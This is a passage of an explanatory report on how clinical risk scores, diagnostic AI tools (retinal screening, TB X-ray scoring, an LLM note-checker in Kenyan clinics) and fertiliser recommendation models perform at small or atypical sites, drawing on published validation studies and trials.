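Epic's predictive tools often perform worse at new hospitals, but not always. Patel and colleagues pooled 22 studies of these tools, covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, well below the range Epic reported. An index that estimates the risk of death within a year or so scored 0.76, compared with 0.89 in Epic's own tests, and a model that predicts missed appointments scored 0.62, compared with 0.77. But the Deterioration Index, which warns that a patient on an ordinary ward may soon need intensive care or die, scored 0.79, close to Epic's 0.80.

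Both models' results varied widely between sites. AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 for the sepsis model and from 0.63 to 0.85 for the Deterioration Index. The Deterioration Index's lowest result came from a study of 500 patients with COVID-19, a much narrower group than a hospital's usual patients.

In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that the studies mostly covered first-generation models, that the current sepsis model can adapt to local differences, and that Epic already advises customers to validate and customise its tools. The first point is fair, since version 2 has done much better than the 0.65 average. But many organisations were still using version 1 in 2025, and a small hospital may not have the minimum of 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters that Epic recommends for fine-tuning.

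### Sicker patients are a bigger problem than small size

In 2023, Lyons and colleagues compared version 1 of the sepsis model at nine US hospitals, using data from more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill, which include many small hospitals. (An early version of a study of Duke University's sepsis model, discussed below, mistakenly reports the opposite of Lyons and colleagues' finding.) Patel and colleagues obtained the figures for each hospital, listed here from most to fewest encounters.

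| Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |

The number of encounters is a poor guide to the AUROC. The two smallest hospitals are almost the same size, but their AUROCs are 0.72 and 0.60. The sepsis rate is a better guide, mainly because the model did little better than chance at the two hospitals where about 12 percent of patients had sepsis. Nine hospitals can at best suggest a pattern, but Version 2 fits it too. Its AUROC was lower at Michigan and Oregon, which contributed only specialist referral centres, than at Emory and MetroHealth.

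With the Deterioration Index, the effect of a hospital's size is easy to confuse with the effect of its intensive care rate. Among seven Yale New Haven hospitals in Patel and colleagues' review, the two with the fewest patients had the lowest AUROCs, 0.77 and 0.72, but they also had the highest rates of intensive care, 5.1 and 5.5 percent. The third-smallest hospital had the lowest rate, 1.3 percent, and the best AUROC, 0.85.

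The likely explanation is that patients who all look ill are hard to rank. At Mass General Brigham, the sepsis model's AUROC for the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Emergency departments see patients with sprained ankles as well as patients with failing organs, and any reasonable score will give the patients with sprained ankles a lower risk.

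This also means a high AUROC at a small hospital can be misleading. Across all encounters at Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.89, but more than two thirds of those encounters were emergency visits by patients who then went home. Among patients the emergency department admitted, it was 0.75. If a small hospital sees many minor cases, a model may have a high overall AUROC there but do much worse on the patients its doctors are unsure about.

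### A model that carried over well

Sepsis Watch is a neural network that Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built from its own 2014 and 2015 records. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC was above 0.9 at all four emergency departments, including two with no hospital attached, even though the training data came from a different type of hospital in another state before COVID-19. The early version of the study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives more detail on each department.

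| Emergency department | Encounters | AUROC | PPV when the model catches 60% of cases | Cases caught when PPV is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 121,131 | 0.919 | 23.9% | 76.2% |
| Barberton | 48,244 | 0.906 | 23.1% | 70.9% |
| Green (standalone) | 22,893 | 0.960 | 16.3% | 27.0% |
| Wadsworth (standalone) | 12,737 | 0.928 | 20.1% | 61.2% |

This is the clearest case of a sepsis model working well at smaller sites. Wadsworth, the smallest, saw about 17 patients a day and would have had about one alert a day at either setting. But AUROC alone is not enough to judge a model. Green had the best AUROC of the four, yet if staff there wanted one alert in five to be correct, the model would catch only 27 percent of sepsis cases. This may be because sepsis was less common there.

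The test used past records, so it did not show whether the alerts would help patients. Summa Health also has 1,300 beds, and its standalone departments can draw on staff and expertise that a remote hospital lacks.

### Moving mortality models between intensive care units

The eICU database holds records from more than 200 US hospitals that took part in a remote monitoring programme for intensive care. Researchers have used it to test how well a model that predicts death in hospital performs when it is developed in one place and used in another.

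Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, trained a model at each of ten hospitals and tested it at the others. The median AUROC was 0.80, and the middle half of results fell between 0.78 and 0.83. Calibration was less reliable, with a median slope of 0.85 and a quarter of the results below 0.73, so the predicted risks were often too extreme. When they trained models on patients from a whole region and tested them in other regions, the median slope was 0.97. Those models had about three times as many training cases, so the improvement may come as much from the extra data as from the mix of hospitals.

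An earlier study, *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (Johnson, Pollard and Naumann, 2018), trained one model on half of a group of 46 hospitals and tested it on the other half. The AUROC at the new hospitals ranged from 0.69 to 0.93, and deaths ranged from 44 percent fewer than the model predicted to 43 percent more. Some of this variation is chance. At a hospital with 40 deaths, chance alone could shift the death count by about 30 percent in either direction. Differences in the quality of care could also contribute.

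Both studies left out small hospitals, which matter most here. Johnson and colleagues dropped any hospital with fewer than 500 stays, and Singh and colleagues used only the ten largest when comparing individual hospitals. They did this because small hospitals have too few patients to measure performance at each one.

Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, avoided this problem by averaging results over 204 hospitals, including the small ones. Pike trained models on 7,762 patients from one institution and tested them on 43,878 patients in the eICU database. Adding trends, such as whether blood pressure was rising or falling, to the simplest model, which used mainly each patient's latest measurements, reduced the average loss by 0.0145 when every patient counted equally and by 0.0139 when every hospital counted equally. The second average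 gives a hospital with 20 patients as much weight as one with 2,000, so small hospitals seem to have gained about as much as large ones.

Pike got a different result after adding information on when and how often staff took measurements. Predictions did not clearly change when every patient counted equally, but they got slightly worse when every hospital counted equally. They improved at 57 percent of the 79 larger hospitals and at 48 percent of all hospitals. Results from a handful of patients are noisy, and noise alone pulls such percentages towards 50, so this is only weak evidence that small hospitals fared worse. It fits the earlier point that measurement habits vary from place to place.

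Training on a wider range of hospitals seems to help. When Pike trained models on eICU patients instead, the same information improved predictions at the original institution, even with the number of training patients held at 7,762. A small hospital choosing between two tools may therefore want to ask how many hospitals each tool's training data came from.

### The few tests at truly small hospitals

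There is little research on rural hospitals. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* covers 14 papers on predictive models. Three of them tested the model on a single random holdout, a group of patients set aside from the same data. Three others repeated this with new random holdouts, and two did no validation. A random holdout cannot show whether a model works at another hospital, and if the holdout is small, a good result may be luck.

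Some of these papers do suggest a rural disadvantage. Two compared rural and urban patients directly, and wherever they found a significant difference, the model did better for urban patients. Two others found that performance in rural areas differed significantly from published figures, and called for models built for particular regions and populations. A Vanderbilt study of two rural hospitals, which shares authors with the review, concluded that such hospitals struggle to produce well-calibrated models.

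Among the sepsis studies, only Dutta and colleagues report separate results for critical access hospitals. Mass General Brigham has two such hospitals, which together had 11,215 encounters in five and a half months.

| | Encounters | Sepsis cases | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic hospitals | 85,513 | 3,354 | 3.9% | 0.88 |
| Community hospitals | 101,766 | 2,376 | 2.3% | 0.90 |
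| Critical access hospitals | 11,215 | 102 | 0.9% | 0.89 |

The model ranked patients as well at the two small hospitals as at the large ones. With 102 cases, the true AUROC at the small hospitals could plausibly be anywhere from 0.86 to 0.92, so a large drop is unlikely. But alerts would be less reliable there. The average PPV across all levels of sensitivity was about 12 percent, compared with 25 percent at the academic hospitals, as expected when sepsis is a quarter as common.

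These two hospitals used a model that their parent system had trained on about 250,000 of its own encounters, an advantage that most small hospitals lack. At their patient volumes, either hospital alone would have needed nearly three years to collect the 35,000 encounters that Epic recommends. An independent hospital could use the model without fine-tuning. The untuned model worked about as well per patient at the three hospitals in Tuttle and colleagues' study as the tuned version did elsewhere. But those were one academic and two community hospitals near Boston, and none of the sepsis studies included an independent rural hospital.

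On this evidence, a hospital's size is a poor predictor of how well a risk score will rank its patients. How ill the patients are, how common the outcome is and how staff take measurements are better reasons to expect a score to perform poorly, and a large hospital can be unusual in any of these. Size matters more when a hospital fine-tunes a score, chooses a threshold or checks whether the score is wrong, because a small hospital has fewer cases to work with.

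## What happened when diagnostic AI was put into small clinics?

Small clinics in Asia and Africa have used three kinds of diagnostic AI long enough to show what goes wrong: software that looks for diabetic damage in eye photographs, software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and language models that check clinicians' notes. The eye software and the language models were mostly accurate, and much of the trouble came from poor photographs, slow connections and alerts that arrived too late. A more basic problem with the X-ray software is that the same score can mean different things in different places.

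### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retinal specialists, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. Half work in Bangkok, while most patients live at least 100 kilometres from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually practise.

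Without AI, a nurse photographs the patient's retinas at a check-up and sends the images to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that most nurses felt able to recognise the disease but not to judge its severity. They usually emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and results typically came back one to two weeks later. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reports waits of up to ten weeks.

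Google built software that could give a result in under ten minutes, with an accuracy of more than 90 percent. Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses using it at 11 Thai clinics. The software rejects any image below a set quality, to avoid diagnosing from an unclear picture. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. The software also needed an internet connection, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited the clinic to ten patients in the first two hours of the day.

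These problems came from lighting, connections and the pace of work, not from wrong diagnoses. But the quality threshold was a design choice, and it suited a well-lit clinic better than a crowded one. Lowering it would send fewer patients away needlessly but would probably cause more wrong readings. Google's team began working with local staff on new procedures, such as letting nurses use their own judgement in borderline cases.

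The diagnoses were mostly accurate. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues tested the software on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme (*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, 2022). It caught 91.4 percent of patients with sight-threatening disease, while regional retina specialists checking the same images caught 84.8 percent. Both correctly cleared about 95 percent of the other patients. However, the clinics referred 31.5 percent of all patients, some because of unreadable images or poor eyesight rather than signs of retinopathy.

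Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, point out that the usual graders in the Thai programme are not retina specialists, so the Thai study does not show how much the software would improve on ordinary screening. It also does not show whether quicker results lead more patients to attend follow-up appointments. Some patients may have no specialist to see, in which case an accurate diagnosis would help them little.

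The software has since screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared its grades with those of US eye doctors on a random sample of images from 4,537 patients at 45 sites. Among readable images, the software caught 97 percent of severe cases and graded the other four cases as moderate, which was enough for a referral. About half of its severe grades were correct, a good rate for a condition that fewer than 4 percent of the patients had. The developers had trained the software partly on images from Indian hospitals, so the setting was not entirely new. The sample left out images on which the doctors could not agree, which probably makes the software look slightly better than it is.

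Unreadable images remained common in India, even though staff took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops to widen the pupils if all three failed. The software rejected 947 of the 4,537 images (21 percent), while the doctors found only 596 (13 percent) unreadable, so at least 351 of the rejected images were good enough for a doctor to read. Among patients over 60, the software rejected about a third, so a clinic with mostly elderly patients would refer many of them just because of a poor image. Brant and colleagues say each institution could in principle set its own quality threshold.

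Google announced in 2024 that partners in India and Thailand would aim to provide 6 million free screenings with the model over ten years. At a rejection rate of 21 percent, more than a million would end without a reading.

### Setting a threshold for tuberculosis software

Many clinics that can take a chest X-ray have nobody trained to read it. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* lists this among the obstacles to screening for tuberculosis (TB) by X-ray, along with how often human readers disagree. Software can score each X-ray instead, and anyone who scores above the clinic's threshold then gives a sputum sample for a laboratory test to diagnose TB. The clinic wastes tests if the threshold is too low, and sends people with infectious TB home untreated if it is too high.

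No single threshold works everywhere. The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against tuberculosis, warns that a score of 30 from one product does not imply the same chance of TB as a 30 from another. Even two versions of one product can differ. The software also tends to miss more cases among women and people with HIV, and to raise more false alarms among men and people with past TB, which can leave scars that look like active disease.

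This is a failure of the model rather than of the equipment, and better cameras or connections would not fix it. WHO therefore advises programmes to calibrate the threshold locally when they introduce the software. TDR, WHO's research and training programme for tropical diseases, has a toolkit for this, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. The logic of such a calibration study is simple:

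1. Recruit people like those the programme will screen. A threshold based on patients with a bad cough may not suit a village where most people feel well.
2. X-ray everyone, record the scores, and test everyone's sputum whatever their score. Testing only the high scorers would hide the cases that the software misses. If testing everyone costs too much, the team can test a random sample of low scorers and scale up the result.
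3. For each possible threshold, count the people with TB who score above it and the sputum tests that the programme would need.
4. Choose a threshold that catches enough cases with the number of tests that the programme can afford.

Suppose a district does this with 5,000 adults, of whom 100 turn out to have TB. The results might look like this.

| Threshold | People with TB above it | People without TB above it | Sputum tests needed | Tests per case found |
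|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95 of 100 | 1,225 of 4,900 | 1,320 | 13.9 |
| 50 | 90 of 100 | 588 of 4,900 | 678 | 7.5 |
| 70 | 78 of 100 | 245 of 4,900 | 323 | 4.1 |

A programme that wants to catch 90 percent of TB cases would choose a threshold of 50. One that can afford only 400 tests would have to choose 70 and would miss 22 people with TB.

The reliability of this choice depends on how many people with TB are in the study, because sensitivity is measured only on them. If 90 out of 100 cases score above the threshold, the true sensitivity could plausibly be between 83 and 94 percent. If 9 out of 10 do, it could be between 60 and 98 percent, a range too wide to be useful. Finding 100 cases means testing about 5,000 people where 2 percent have TB, or 1,000 where 10 percent do. Few small clinics could test that many people alone. A district or national programme would have to do it, and the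 resulting threshold may not suit a clinic whose patients are unusual for the district.

Some options cost less than a full study. Some countries already have data from national surveys of how common TB is, and *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms* (Vanobberghen, Keter and Jacobs, 2024) concludes that such surveys can help set thresholds for screening the general population. The Stop TB Partnership lists three alternatives to a full study: keeping one threshold throughout ("set and forget"), adjusting it in reaction to problems, and recalibrating it repeatedly as results come in. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler calibration method, developed while screening people aged 15 and over in Tondo, a crowded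 part of Manila.

If only people above the threshold have a sputum test, a programme that adjusts the threshold from routine results can see that it is wasting tests but not that it is missing cases. It may therefore keep raising the threshold, since each change appears to be an improvement. Testing a few randomly chosen people below the threshold would guard against this. WHO also recommends continued monitoring after the first calibration, including comparing the software's results with those of human readers and laboratory tests, and checking what share of X-rays it marks as abnormal. A sudden change in that share could mean that the patients, the X-ray machine or the software version has changed.

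Setting a local threshold cannot improve how well the software ranks patients. If scarring gives many people without TB the same scores as people with it, every threshold will either miss cases or cause many false alarms. For patients who have had TB before, a clinic may do better to rely on the sputum test.

### A language model that checks clinicians' notes

Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care. They train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. They treat patients of all ages and often have no senior doctor to consult. At Penda Health, a network of 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, clinical officers have used AI Consult, a tool that sends their notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and returns the model's comments.

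The first version, from 2024, worked only when the clinician clicked a button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reports on 1,469 visits in which clinicians used it. Reviewing doctors found that 99 percent of the responses were at least mostly in line with local guidelines. But 115 responses (7.8 percent) contained potentially harmful advice, most often an unsuitable medicine, and clinicians adopted at least part of it in 67 cases. Follow-up reviews found that none of this advice had injured a patient. In 118 visits, the tool helped reduce a risk in the clinician's own notes.

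Some of the tool's mistakes occurred because it did not account for local conditions. It read "FGC", which the clinicians use for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". In a small case of concept shift, it also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95 percent as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's own staff had earlier checked 100 random visits and found no unsafe advice in the 99 they could assess. If 7.8 percent of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 would be less than 1 in 1,000, so either the tool's advice had changed or the two sets of reviewers defined harm differently. The later reviewers classed only 2.5 percent of responses as major safety concerns, and at that rate a sample of 99 would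 contain none about 8 percent of the time. A clinic auditing a tool should therefore decide in advance what counts as harmful, and should not treat a sample of 100 with no harmful advice as strong evidence that the tool is safe.

Penda released a second version in January 2025. It runs automatically and shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Korom and colleagues describe several problems that Penda found during testing and in the first month of use.

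| Problem | Source of the problem | What Penda did |
|---|---|---|
| Advice came after the clinician had told the patient what would happen next | Workflow | Made the tool check each part of the notes as soon as the clinician moved on from it |
| Too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history | Instructions to the model | Set a more lenient threshold, with examples of what deserves a red alert |
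| Requests for tests that the clinics did not have | Model's lack of local knowledge | Revised the instructions |
| Slow replies when many clinicians used the tool at once | Software and connection | Rewrote the code, which cut the average wait to under three seconds |
| Notes written after the patient had gone to collect medicine | Workflow | Coached clinicians to write notes during the visit |

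Penda adapted the model to Kenya without retraining it. Staff wrote instructions covering common local diseases, Kenyan guidelines and the clinics' own protocols, and sent these to the model with each patient's notes. A clinic could do the same with another language model, but it could not easily alter the eye or X-ray software. Some clinicians still asked for closer agreement with Kenyan guidelines and for advice that reflected which drugs were available locally.

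### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied the second version over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to it. For the other half, Penda ran the tool as a silent trial, so the researchers could see which alerts these clinicians would have received. Then 108 doctors checked the notes from 5,666 visits for errors, without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

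In the main period of the study, diagnostic errors were 16 percent less common with the tool and treatment errors were 13 percent less common. That works out to diagnostic errors in about 29 percent of visits with the tool, compared with 35 percent without it, and treatment errors in about 49 percent, compared with 57 percent. These estimates are rough because two doctors who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than they would have by chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

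The benefit was smaller in the first month, when treatment errors were only 4 percent less common with the tool. At first, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, about as often as clinicians without it would have. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the others. The language model was GPT-4o throughout, so the improvement probably came from better instructions, software and working habits. But the study did not test these changes separately, and the uncertainty ranges for the two periods overlap.

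One infant's death shows how much can depend on whether the clinician sees an alert. In the first month, a clinician with access to the tool saw an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen. The tool produced several red alerts that recommended giving oxygen and checking the child's breathing again. At that stage the alerts did not always appear on screen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

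In three other incidents, the model itself failed to suggest a safer alternative. One involved a medicine unsafe in early pregnancy, another a child wrongly diagnosed with a peptic ulcer, and the third a positive test for a stomach infection that the clinician had missed. Korom and colleagues found no incident in which the tool's advice created a new danger.

### No clear benefit to patients so far

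Fewer errors in the notes would matter most if patients also did better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether they did in a randomised trial at Penda's 16 clinics, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

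Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of those whose clinicians did not. But the two groups came from different mixes of clinics; one clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients in the AI group and 9 percent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. That range corresponds to between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

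This is compatible with the earlier study. Doctors there found treatment errors in more than half of visits conducted without the tool, yet only 2 percent of the trial's control patients had a treatment failure, so most such errors do no visible harm within two weeks. Even if treatment errors caused every failure, 13 percent fewer errors would lower the failure rate only from 2.0 to about 1.7 percent, unless the tool mainly prevented the most dangerous errors. The trial was designed to detect a larger fall, to 1 percent. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

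It is also possible that the tool improved the notes more than the care. In both studies, doctors judged quality largely from what clinicians had written, and the tool prompted clinicians to write more. In the trial, the odds that a doctor would rate the diagnosis as appropriate were 74 percent higher with the tool, but there was no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or in how often clinicians diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents the language model cost, though running the tool has other costs.

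Some benefits may be too rare for a trial of this size to measure. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a sign of a heart defect in an infant and credited AI Consult with helping her catch it. She said that on any other day the child would have gone home. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment.

The trial's safety results were reassuring, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Independent reviewers did not attribute any of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool. Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 92 percent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 percent at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

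These results may not carry over to a remote clinic. Penda's clinics are urban and have electronic records, regular audits and staff who could spend months improving the tool. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with lower standards of care might gain more because they have more errors to prevent. But those clinics would also find it harder to fix slow software or coach their staff. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably make fewer mistakes, but its usefulness would still depend on what the clinician types and whether the advice appears in time.

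Research is moving towards more rural settings and staff with less training. In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) describe a plan to record consultations between community health workers and patients in two districts of Rwanda and assess whether language models could help with referrals and treatment plans. Many of these workers have no formal clinical training, so even an imperfect tool might improve their patients' care.

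## Does fertiliser advice built on typical fields suit small, mixed farms?

Fertiliser advice suits a small farm poorly if the farm's crops respond less to fertiliser than those in the developers' trials, or if its fertiliser costs more. Even on the farms they were designed for, tools often recommend rates far from the best one, although small errors cost the farmer little. In Nigeria, smallholders who received advice from an app harvested more than those who did not, but there is little evidence that this was because the app tailored the rate to each field.

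### Calculating the most profitable rate

Agronomists start from a yield response curve, which shows how much grain a field produces at each rate of fertiliser. To measure one, they grow the same crop on neighbouring plots with different amounts of nitrogen, usually the nutrient that limits cereals most. The first kilograms add a lot of grain, later ones add less, and eventually the curve levels off. A common formula for the rising part is

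Y = a + bN − cN²

where N is the nitrogen applied and Y is the yield, both in kilograms per hectare. The yield without nitrogen is a, the return on the first kilogram is about b, and c determines how fast the return shrinks. One more kilogram of nitrogen adds about b − 2cN kilograms of grain.

That kilogram pays for itself as long as the extra grain is worth more than the nitrogen. Let r be the price ratio, which is the price of a kilogram of nitrogen divided by the price of a kilogram of grain. The most profitable rate, N*, is the one at which b − 2cN has fallen to r:

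N* = (b − r) / 2c

If b is less than r, even the first kilogram loses money and the farmer should apply none.

In an invented example, a tool's developers run their trials on typical farms where b is 24, c is 0.06 and r is 5. Yields there stop rising at 200 kg of nitrogen per hectare, but the most profitable rate is 158 kg. A small farm has the same c, but its soil is poorer, so b is 15, and it buys its fertiliser from a distant shop, so r is 10. Its yields stop rising at 125 kg, and its most profitable rate is 42 kg.

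| Per hectare | Typical farm, typical advice | Small farm, typical advice | Small farm, right rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen applied | 158 kg | 158 kg | 42 kg |
| Extra grain | 2,294 kg | 938 kg | 524 kg |
| Cost of nitrogen, in grain | 790 kg | 1,580 kg | 420 kg |
| Gain or loss, in grain | +1,504 kg | −642 kg | +104 kg |

Following the typical advice leaves the small farm about 640 kg of grain worse off than using no nitrogen, while the right rate gains it about 100 kg. The weaker response is a concept shift, because the same dose produces a smaller harvest. The weaker response alone would not have caused a loss, since with nitrogen at the typical price, the small farm would still have gained about 150 kg from the typical advice.

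Smaller errors matter much less, because profit changes little near the best rate. Until the curve levels off, the loss is c times the square of the error, so a rate that is 20 kg off loses 24 kg of grain and one that is 30 kg off loses 54 kg. Wang and Yang (2026), in *Accurate prediction is not profitable advice*, found almost the same median losses, 23 and 52 kg, on measured wheat curves.

Real farms can face prices and responses like those in the example. In the UK, the price ratio rose from 4.1 in January 2020 to 10.7 in January 2023. *Science-based decision support for formulating crop fertilizer recommendations in sub-Saharan Africa* (Rurinda, Zingore and colleagues, 2020) reports weak responses in trials on maize farms. In northern Tanzania, a quarter of the fields gained 0.5 tonnes or less from at least 100 kg of nitrogen. That is at most 5 kg of grain per kilogram of nitrogen, less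 than the small farm in the example would get per kilogram from 125 kg.

### Large misses on typical farms

Maize fields in the US Midwest are the typical case for most American nitrogen tools. In *Corn nitrogen rate recommendation tools' performance*, Ransom, Kitchen and colleagues (2020) compared 31 recommendations with the measured optimum at 49 sites in eight Midwest states. About half the sites were on farmers' fields and the rest on research stations. At each site, they grew maize at eight nitrogen rates from 0 to 315 kg per hectare and calculated the most profitable rate from a fitted response curve. They tested nitrogen applied all at planting and nitrogen split between planting and a later dose, and counted a tool twice if it covered both. Most of the tools are formulas or soil tests rather than AI, but they are meant to predict the same thing as AI tools.

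The optimum fertiliser rate ranged from 0 to 315 kg. Only 10 of the 31 recommendations tended to be higher where the optimum was higher, and the best of them explained 20 percent of the variation in the optimum between sites. The table shows some of the results for split applications. The typical miss is the root-mean-square error, an average that gives large misses extra weight.

| How the tool sets the rate | Typical miss, kg per hectare | Sites within 30 kg of the optimum |
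|---|---|---|
| Soil nitrate test in late spring | 70 | 37% |
| Most profitable rate in past trials in the region | 72 | 42% |
| Sensor that measures light reflected by the crop | 83 | 44% |
| Farmer's or research station's usual rate | 84 | 29% |
| Expected yield times a fixed factor | 113 | 18% |
| Maize-N, a computer model of crop and soil | 122 | 14% |

The optimum had a standard deviation of 70 kg. Someone who knew the average optimum in advance and applied it everywhere would therefore have missed by about 70 kg, the same as the best tool. The rate from past regional trials came close to this without any information about the individual field, so here too a pooled estimate did about as well as a local one.

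Some of the misses may come from errors in the measured optimum. When Wang and Yang left one observation out of a wheat curve, the optimum moved by a median of 23 kg. Ransom and colleagues tested more rates per site, so their optima are probably more precise, but not exact.

Weather was a larger problem, because heavy rain can remove nitrogen from the soil after a farmer applies it. Ten recommendations tracked the optimum overall, but when Ransom and colleagues looked at each of the three years separately, six of the ten did so in only one year.

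After counting the cost of soil tests and spreading the fertiliser, most tools earned $50 to $154 per hectare less than the optimum, and most differences between them were too small to be statistically clear. Maize-N earned $269 less because it often recommended too little. Its developers built it for the western Midwest, and its settings may need changing elsewhere, especially on farms outside the Midwest.

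### Machine learning has not solved the problem

Wang and Yang tested six kinds of model on 892 measured curves of wheat's response to fertiliser from two long-running English experiments, Broadbalk and Woburn. They trained the models on Broadbalk, predicted each year from the others, and scored each recommendation by the profit it lost compared with the best rate on the measured curve. They compared the models with RB209, the standard UK guide, which accounts for soil, previous crop and expected yield but not prices.

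At price ratios up to 6, every model lost more profit than RB209. The models outperformed it once the ratio reached about 7, because RB209's recommendation stayed at 219 kg while the best rate fell to 174 kg at the highest prices. British growers faced such prices only during a short crisis. A farm that always pays a lot for nitrogen needs advice that accounts for price, but the formula for N* does this without machine learning.

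The next table gives losses on the Broadbalk curves across a range of price ratios. The last row is for the RB209 rate adjusted part of the way towards the model's.

| Source of the rate | Median loss, kg of grain per hectare | Loss in the worst 10% of cases | Curves with a loss above 300 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| RB209 | 35 | 562 | 42 |
| Machine learning alone | 70 | 872 | 62 |
| RB209 adjusted by machine learning | 33 | 518 | 37 |

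A model can predict yields well and still give poor fertiliser advice, because the best rate depends on the slope of the yield curve, not its height. In one of Wang and Yang's illustrations, a predicted curve is wrong by 1.5 tonnes everywhere but has the right slope, so it still gives the best rate. Another is off by only 0.24 tonnes but levels off too slowly, so its recommended rate is 50 kg too high. Across the six models, how accurately a model predicted yield had almost no relation to how profitable its advice was. A seller's claim that a tool predicts yields accurately therefore gives a farmer little reason to trust its fertiliser advice.

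It is unclear how well even the best of these methods carries over to another site. Wang and Yang developed a correction on Broadbalk that pulls each recommendation towards the average for its group of fields, and report that it cut the median loss at Woburn by 43 percent without retraining. *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, reports a cut of only 24 percent at Woburn when whole seasons are scored, and the improvement could easily be due to chance. Losses can also be much larger in bad years. On Broadbalk, the uncorrected recommendations lost 2 to 3 tonnes of grain per hectare in 2002 and 2022, compared with 0.13 tonnes in the median year. A small farm may not be able to absorb a loss that large, even if losses are small in most years.

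Wang and colleagues also ran field trials in England. In five trials in 2024–25, yields under the tool's plan did not differ significantly from those under standard practice. In one, the tool recommended 197 kg of nitrogen instead of 320 kg, and the yield was 0.36 tonnes lower. Even if that difference was real, the nitrogen saved would be worth about 0.6 tonnes of grain, assuming a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 5 kg of grain. However, grain protein was lower in all five trials, and clearly lower in four, while millers typically want 13 percent protein.

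The next season, a language model revised the plans to fit growers' circumstances, and an agronomist checked each change. In two trials, the revised plans used 24 and 12.5 percent less nitrogen than standard practice, again without a significant difference in yield. In one trial, protein was 12.9 percent, just below the milling standard, compared with 13.3 percent under standard practice. But with four plots per treatment, these trials could have missed a yield loss of several hundred kilograms per hectare.

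### Can anyone set the rate for one small field?

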